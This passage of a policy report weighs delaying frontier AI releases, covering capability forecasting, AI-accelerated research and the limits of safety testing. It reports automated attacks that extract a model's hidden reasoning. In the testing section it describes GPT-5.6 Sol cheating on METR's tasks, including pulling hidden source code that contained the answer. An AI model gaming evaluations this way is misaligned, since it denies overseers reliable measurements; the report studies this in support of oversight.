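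General release also helps attackers indirectly, because distillation can copy a model's skills without its safeguards, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. The most valuable material for copying is the hidden reasoning a model generates before it answers. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This improvement covers only one way of copying a model, and it came after OpenAI had put the earlier model on sale. Anyone who had already extracted reasoning from that model could keep it.

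The argument is weaker outside cybersecurity. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. If a model suddenly became able to help design pathogens, giving it to attackers and defenders at the same time would favour the attackers.

### Rivals and the cost of waiting

President Trump summed up the competitive argument in September by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. Sacks said of China in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that if Americans "just pause all development, they will race ahead". On this view, a developer that waits gives up its lead and protects nobody, because someone less careful will soon offer the same abilities.

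Evidence suggests that rivals are close in capability and keep releasing models. Chinese companies published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. One of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, though that doesn't establish that the two match in their most dangerous abilities. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies that call for restraint also compete hard. Ten days after Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later.

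Companies that have delayed say that delay hurts them. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei called the resulting delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

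Both companies want credit for restraint, so they have a reason to stress how much they are giving up. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

Amodei shares his opponents' worry about authoritarian states, but he concludes that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". On this view, a company can give up part of its lead to work on safety.

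After a jump in capability, the argument that rivals will release anyway holds only if they have something comparable. If a model is well ahead of the trend, rivals may have no equivalent for a while. The developer then loses sales and some of its lead by waiting, but it keeps the new abilities away from the public, and an early release could help rivals catch up by copying. The competitive argument is much stronger if the methods behind the jump are already widely known or if another company is about to launch a similar model. The developer often can't tell which situation it is in, because its rivals' best models are also unreleased. OpenAI complains of a related problem, that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

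Sacks was warning against a pause in all development, which would shrink the lead far more than holding back one model for two months. But if China is as close as he believes, even a two-month delay matters.

### Whether the danger is overstated, and who should decide

Jensen Huang told CBS News, without offering a calculation, that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, and he called scaring people "irresponsible" (Financial Express, *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*). Weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

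Jensen Huang's full interview was more moderate than the headlines. *黄仁勋专访火力全开* (小金牙, 2026) reports him saying that companies should move as fast as they can without shipping unsafe products, and that the concern about safety is not wrong. He thinks AI laboratories are turning into product companies and must move many more researchers and much more computing power into safety. He compared them to the aviation industry, where he said more people work on safety than on developing new aircraft. The comparison helps the case for delaying deployment, since manufacturers test whether a new aircraft can fly before airlines carry passengers in it.

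Trump has been more dismissive. CBS News reported that he called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", and he has claimed that the industry already has enough regulation. But he signed an accord with leading AI companies in which they promised to police themselves, and OpenAI cites that accord as one reason for admitting outside evaluators.

Sacks says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", but he told CBS News that developers are responsible for making their products safe, adding, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, he told them to "go ahead", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, but he objects to making it a legal requirement. In August he called proposals for government testing and approval before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to American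 vehicle-licensing offices, which are known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products and that China would win if AI had to wait in the same way.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, took a similar position. According to a brief paraphrase by Freedom Bunker, he told the laboratories to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has said that alignment can be "the gating factor for scaling" as the company approaches the frontier. Amazon, which has not backed an industry-wide slowdown, also says that companies should release models only after rigorous testing.

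Doubts about extinction therefore don't settle whether to delay a particular release. A developer could agree with Huang about 2030 and still hold back a model that might break into other companies' systems. Most of these opponents would let a company make that choice. They disagree with Amodei mainly over whether a government should be able to impose a delay.

Sacks and Huang would rely on existing law and the market instead of government approval. Sacks argues that developers already face enormous product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid products that behave unpredictably. Huang suspects that companies asking for new rules want "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Developers can already be sued under existing law. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The European Union's strict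 product-liability rules begin to apply on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Liability works best when a company can foresee a harm and afford to pay for it. After an unexpected jump in capability, a company may not know which harms to guard against, and none could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Sacks could reply that a government agency would know no more about unforeseen hazards than the developer does, and that waiting for its tests would delay harmless models too. That objection applies to Amodei's proposals where they call for mandatory testing of every frontier model. It applies less where they would block only models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, since most new models would then not have to wait.

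## How far jumps in capability can be forecast

Developers can predict a model's average error before they finish training it, but they have a much poorer record of predicting which tasks it will suddenly be able to do. Sacks's reply assumes that nobody can foresee a new hazard, but only some properties of a future model are unpredictable.

### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Suppose a task takes 30 steps and any mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the whole task with probability *p*³⁰.

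| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

A tester who counts wrong steps can see steady improvement while one who counts only finished tasks sees a sudden jump. If a task has 30 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% lifts the success rate for the whole task from almost zero to 4%. Raising accuracy to 98% lifts the success rate to 55%. Moving from 90% to 91% on each step adds less than two percentage points to the success rate, whereas moving from 98% to 99% adds 19.

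Small tests can make jumps in capability look more sudden than they are. A model with a 4% chance of finishing a task will fail all of 20 attempts about 44% of the time. Its developer may then record a score of zero, and if the next model scores 21%, the improvement will look like a jump from 0% instead of 4%.

In real work, however, one misunderstanding can spoil many steps at once, and when mistakes cluster this way the model finishes more tasks than the formula predicts. Models can also check their own work. If a model that is right on 95% of steps learns to catch and repair half its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 97.5% and its chance of finishing more than doubles, to 47%. Better checking can therefore produce an apparent jump even if the model has learned nothing new about the subject.

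### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, GPT-3's scores on arithmetic with numbers of a few digits stayed close to zero until model size reached about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

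Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols it got wrong, most of the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain emergent abilities by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

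The two groups agreed about more of the data than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and that models' underlying predictions improved while their scores stayed flat. But they added that this did not reveal the scale at which a score would start to rise. Schaeffer's group showed that a smooth curve often underlies the jump. To use that curve, a forecaster must find it before the jump and know which point on it corresponds to success.

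A developer deciding whether to release a model has another reason to care about the jump, because many harms occur only if the whole task is completed. An intruder who completes 28 of the 30 steps needed to enter a hospital's network hasn't entered it. The hospital's risk therefore follows the jump in the table's right-hand column rather than the smooth change in the middle one.

A model can even become dangerous before the visible jump in its capability. If failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, an attacker whose model succeeds 4% of the time needs only 50 tries for an 87% chance of at least one success. A person trying to make a pathogen would need a more reliable model, because each failure uses much more material and time and carries a greater risk of being caught. Two hazards with the same success rate in testing can therefore become serious at different times.

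In OpenAI's Chrome test, the success rate rose from 31.5% to 53.5% between two models. If the attack consisted of 30 equally hard steps, accuracy on each step would have risen only from about 96.2% to 97.9%. A per-step gain that looks trivial can therefore be a large change for the people who maintain the browser.

### Predicting tasks from loss

Researchers usually forecast a model's abilities in two stages. They first use the amount of computing power and data in training to predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They then use the loss to predict the model's performance on particular tasks.

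Some measures of a large model's performance can be forecast well from smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. The forecasts were less reliable for a task in which models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given the odds at the time, without being swayed by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

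Later studies disagree about the second stage. Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that models with the same loss performed about equally well on the same tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, however, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a particular value, even with gradual scoring rules. Their result supports using loss to compare models' capabilities and is evidence against the view that the choice of scoring rule explains every jump.

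A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. Samir Gadre and colleagues, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), predicted a model's average error over a group of tasks using a twentieth of the computing power, but had less success with individual tasks. Schaeffer and other co-authors identified one reason in 2024. The score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still lose the mark because a wrong answer has become even more probable.

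More recently, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a predictable curve only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the curve entirely. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from training compute, without first predicting loss, provided that the ratio of data to model size stayed fixed. Both findings can be true because Krajewski's group controlled the training recipe. Their method may not work as well for a company that changes its recipe to try to leap ahead.

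Charlie Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast when a specific ability will appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), they gave weaker models extra training on examples of a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They used this earlier appearance to estimate when models without the extra training would acquire the ability, in some cases predicting it for models trained with up to four times as much compute. A developer could try this for a danger it had already identified, but it would need to collect suitable examples, and for some weapons it might not want such examples to exist.

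### Pachocki's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which he disclosed how the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen from GPT-3.5 onwards. He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on limits based partly on it.

Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token (a word or part of a word) as it would be of a coin toss. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of that number and is the same as the loss. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The second column of the table below converts the published figures to perplexity, assuming they use the usual natural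 logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | About 2.2 or fewer | Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model at about 0.76, Pachocki writes, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. He thinks something as sudden could happen in AI research. Simple, useful ideas in the field have sometimes gone unnoticed for years, and he expects that AI could find many of them as soon as 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety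 Limits*.

He expects models at the next level, between 0.68 and 0.70, to gain further transformative abilities, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". It also wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI, put it more bluntly: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

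Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's list of four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Companies use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. Predicting the next token is not itself a task anyone cares about. The measure leaves out improvements made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of what people write is inherently unpredictable.

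The numbers become harder to interpret as they fall because the minimum is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that no model could get below 0.60. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left, though the second fall would look half as big on a graph. Pachocki therefore expects progress to appear slower near the minimum while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence.

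Forecasts based on pretraining loss leave out later training, and this has already mattered a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from about 126 to 153. A forecast based only on the loss would have missed this gain, most of which came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The loss began falling quickly again with GPT-5.3.

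The shape of the curve is also open to question. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies trends in AI, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small.

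According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind have a different objection, that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A model can confidently predict nearly all of a long text and still get the one crucial token wrong. Work from January 2026 showed mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. If a model becomes more confident, its accuracy has to rise by a matching amount for it to score better on perplexity.

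Comparing models from different companies is hard but possible. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, using the same tokenizer, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies with different tokenizers could measure loss per byte instead. They would still need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

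The mathematical breakthrough shows why a correlation between loss and ability is hard to use. OpenAI was improving its models' reasoning, tools and later training while it lowered the loss, so the new results at 0.76 may have had several causes. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts that it shows the lower loss was responsible. One company's history also includes only a handful of loss levels at which something striking appeared. These make another surprise at 0.68 to 0.70 plausible, but they are too few to show how likely it is, and people looking back tend to remember the levels at which something happened.

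### Recent systems against the forecasts

Most claims that AI has beaten expectations cite the measures on which it did. A fair test has to include the others.

Hacking is the clearest case of faster progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that these doubled about every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded even that trend. If models can manage one-hour tasks now, a doubling time of eight months means they will manage 2.8-hour tasks in a year, while a doubling time of 4.7 months means they will manage tasks of almost six hours. A company that had planned its defences around the earlier figure would have been badly late, but it would have been right about the direction of progress and known which ability to watch.

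Performance on ARC-AGI-3 also rose fast. The test consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored about 0.5% when it came out in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers. The test had no earlier scores from which to draw a trend, so the rise is startling compared with people's impressions more than with a forecast. Astra's two scores, from the same day, also show that better elicitation can produce a jump after training has finished.

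Forecasters who gave probabilities for AI's performance on benchmarks did badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, about AI's progress. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other benchmarks. They made these forecasts before ChatGPT was released, when they had seen much less than forecasters have today, but the institute has said that the median expert on its more recent panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

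By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index, the best-known broad measure of capability, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later, a rate of about 15 points a year. Extending the trend from the 2024 and 2025 models would have given close to the right scores for the best public models of early and mid-2026.

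The same index shows how such a forecast fails. Models without reasoning had been improving by only six points a year. Extending that trend from September 2024, when the best of them scored about 133, would have given a forecast of roughly 143 for June 2026, almost 20 points too low. The aggregate score was easy to forecast until developers found a new way to improve models.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a useful test of forecasting because it gave dates. It described AI systems taking over AI research and leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been slower than predicted, at very roughly 65% of the forecast pace, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

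In November 2026, thezvi judged that the acceleration METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario, which had AI tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods rather than hardware) in January 2027. On one reading, METR's findings imply a two- to threefold increase by October 2026. A forecast can therefore overestimate the pace of benchmark progress in one year and underestimate the pace of research in the next.

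Public forecasts of general AI have also moved later. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a fuller kind of general AI, both later than in early 2025. This is weak evidence of slower progress because the questions set particular conditions. The weaker system must, among other things, play an old video game well after limited practice, and the fuller one must assemble a complicated model car. Software can improve very quickly without making a system better at assembling the car. The forecasts also predate METR's November findings.

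Two patterns explain much of this disagreement. People forecasting single benchmarks, or the length of a particular kind of task, have tended to be too cautious. Those forecasting a complete transformation have tended to give dates that were too early or that they later had to move back. Forecasts of the average across the whole field have been the most accurate. None of these records includes a forecast of whether a particular dangerous ability would appear in a particular model, which is what a developer most needs to know.

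### Anthropic's pace of development

METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before, which makes Epoch AI's index less reassuring. The public record contains no comparable change in pace for the industry as a whole.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic began the period behind. By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. When this second period began, the best Claude model was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and by the end Anthropic held the record. A company that is catching up can improve faster than before even if the leading score keeps rising at its old rate.

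The result depends on where the second period ends. If it ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, the rate drops to 18 points a year and the ratio to 1.4. Each score also has a margin of error of a few points. METR had more data, including the scores of unreleased models, and thezvi attributes the estimate's rise to those models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had put its own acceleration at at least 1.5 times. A later card gave about 1.7, and the newest internal models brought METR's figure to 1.9.

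Whether the acceleration will last depends partly on its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, The Indian Express reported. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress. OpenAI, by contrast, says its own loss fell much faster in 2026 mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly because of automation, according to The Free Press Journal. Outsiders can estimate future progress from spending and data centre construction if investment is the main cause. But if AI is the main cause, each improvement may speed up the next, in which case a line drawn through past scores will underestimate future progress.

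Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the second possibility seriously. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She reasons backwards from the doubling of progress:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power and on better methods. If the whole is moving twice as fast and computing power isn't growing any faster than before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
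2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from the computing power they use for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster, and the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate. To keep up the new pace, the boost from AI must keep rising, and by now it may be about tenfold.

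Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported, but the agreement is not strong support because both figures are very uncertain. The second step is especially sensitive to the weight given to labour. If that weight were one third instead of one half, labour productivity would have to rise by the cube of the improvement in methods, or eight to 27 times.

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, sooner than most outside researchers had projected. She calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. thezvi agrees that the situation is grim but says the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Because Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, readers cannot check how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

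METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster.

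Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on tests of public models and reports rapid progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. It also reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for forecasters as well as testers because projecting a trend depends on accurate recent measurements.

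### Averages and particular dangers

Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on individual tasks because a broad index contains many tasks of different lengths and difficulties. The jumps on these tasks happen at different times, so the average rises fairly smoothly.

To apply the 30-step example to an attack, suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of steps today and newer models halve this rate every six months. Models will complete half of all 30-step tasks after about 13 months, and half of all 100-step tasks after about 23 months. A forecaster who knows the trend perfectly but cannot tell whether the attack takes 30 steps or 100 is still unsure, by about ten months, when models will succeed at it half the time.

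In practice, nobody knows the trend exactly. If the error rate starts to halve every three months, both attacks become possible in half the time, and the 100-step attack becomes possible before the forecaster expected the 30-step one. Better prompts or tools can also bring the date forward without any change to the model. An attacker who can tolerate many failures does not have to wait until the success rate reaches one half.

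These uncertainties are manageable if someone has already identified the danger. A developer can break an attack into steps, measure how well current models do on each, and estimate a range of dates. It can also train a weaker model on the task to see how close the ability is, as Snell's group did. The forecast will not be precise to the month, but the developer can have its tests ready by the earliest plausible date.

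Forecasters cannot make such a calculation for an ability that nobody has named. Before Anthropic's unreleased models found their attack on new encryption standards, a forecaster could have said that the models' mathematics would improve, but cryptographers would not have known from that which standard to examine. OpenAI is in a similar position. It has a rough idea from Pachocki's figures of the level at which another surprise might come, but not of what the surprise would be.

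If a developer expects a training run to produce an unusually large drop in loss or rise in a broad capability index, it can reserve people and computing power before training begins for an open-ended search for capabilities it did not predict. It can estimate when that search should start, but not how long it will take to understand what the search finds.

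## How long safety testing takes and what it can miss

A developer that delays a release until safety testing catches up assumes that testing can catch up. Testers can run some checks overnight, but other checks take months, and the developer may have trained a stronger model by the time those are finished.

### Months for GPT-4, days for its successors

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but was giving testers only days for o3, a newer reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the testing had become less thorough and had too few resources. OpenAI had reportedly run its most demanding tests for biological misuse only on older and weaker models. Those tests need custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. City AM's *OpenAI cuts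 safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a tester who thought this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The real contrast was probably smaller. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects what developers and evaluators have published about testing times. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand. On that list, METR's work on o3 and a smaller related model lasted 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but its system card doesn't give the time each tester had with the model.

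Windows Central, citing an unnamed source, reported that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work. Testers with only a week would have missed them unless they already knew where to look.

Outside evaluators have had much less time with recent models. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from OpenAI's system card, and the others come from miclchen's list.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model |
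|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI, its American counterpart | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | 3 days |

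Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed company practice in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and found that evaluators still typically get days rather than weeks.

An outside evaluator with a finished set of questions may need only a week. SecureBio ran its biology tests on two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days. Inventing a new test takes longer. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. It reported results for GPT-6 Astra but warned that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had so little time. OpenAI disclosed that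 the UK institute could not complete one group of its tests on the same model.

Testers need new experiments more than usual after a capability jump, so a testing period that is long enough for a routine upgrade can be far too short for a model with unexpected abilities.

### A trial that outlasted its models

The best public test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work took eight weeks to run and almost six more months to be published. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants worked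 through tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

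That range makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it is consistent with either a modest benefit or none. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 300 people per group, by a standard formula, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

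Developers released newer models while the study was under way. Participants got access to GPT-5 when the trial had about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in its final week. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer that had held back a mid-2025 model until the study appeared would have waited nearly eight months for a result that didn't settle the question. It could have seen the raw results after two months, but that is still longer than any outside window in the table.

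Faster tests can give a different impression from the laboratory trial. On a set of 322 virology questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22%. Yet participants in the trial, including those with AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Written tests measure whether a model knows the answer. Assessing the risk from beginners requires the slower test, which measured whether they could get the answer from the model and then carry it out by hand.

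OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as "High" for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. Acting before slow tests are finished is reasonable when safeguards are available, because the company can apply them now and loosen them later.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being informative when a model gets nearly everything right. METR (2026) ran into a messier version of this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted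 such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR.

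METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is sensible for a routine release, but it cannot detect a capability jump because it assumes that there hasn't been one. METR's case against a jump therefore depended entirely on the other scores from OpenAI, the model's developer.

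Cybersecurity tests are also becoming less useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI then built a new test set from 20 flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. It has also retired two older cybersecurity tests that no longer challenge its models, and may retire two of its four main biology tests.

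A replacement for an exhausted test takes time to build and has no past scores, so testers cannot tell at first whether a high score on it marks a jump. They can run older models on it for comparison if those models are still available. Some existing tests still have plenty of room to measure the next model. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's suites, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

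### Abilities that the test does not draw out

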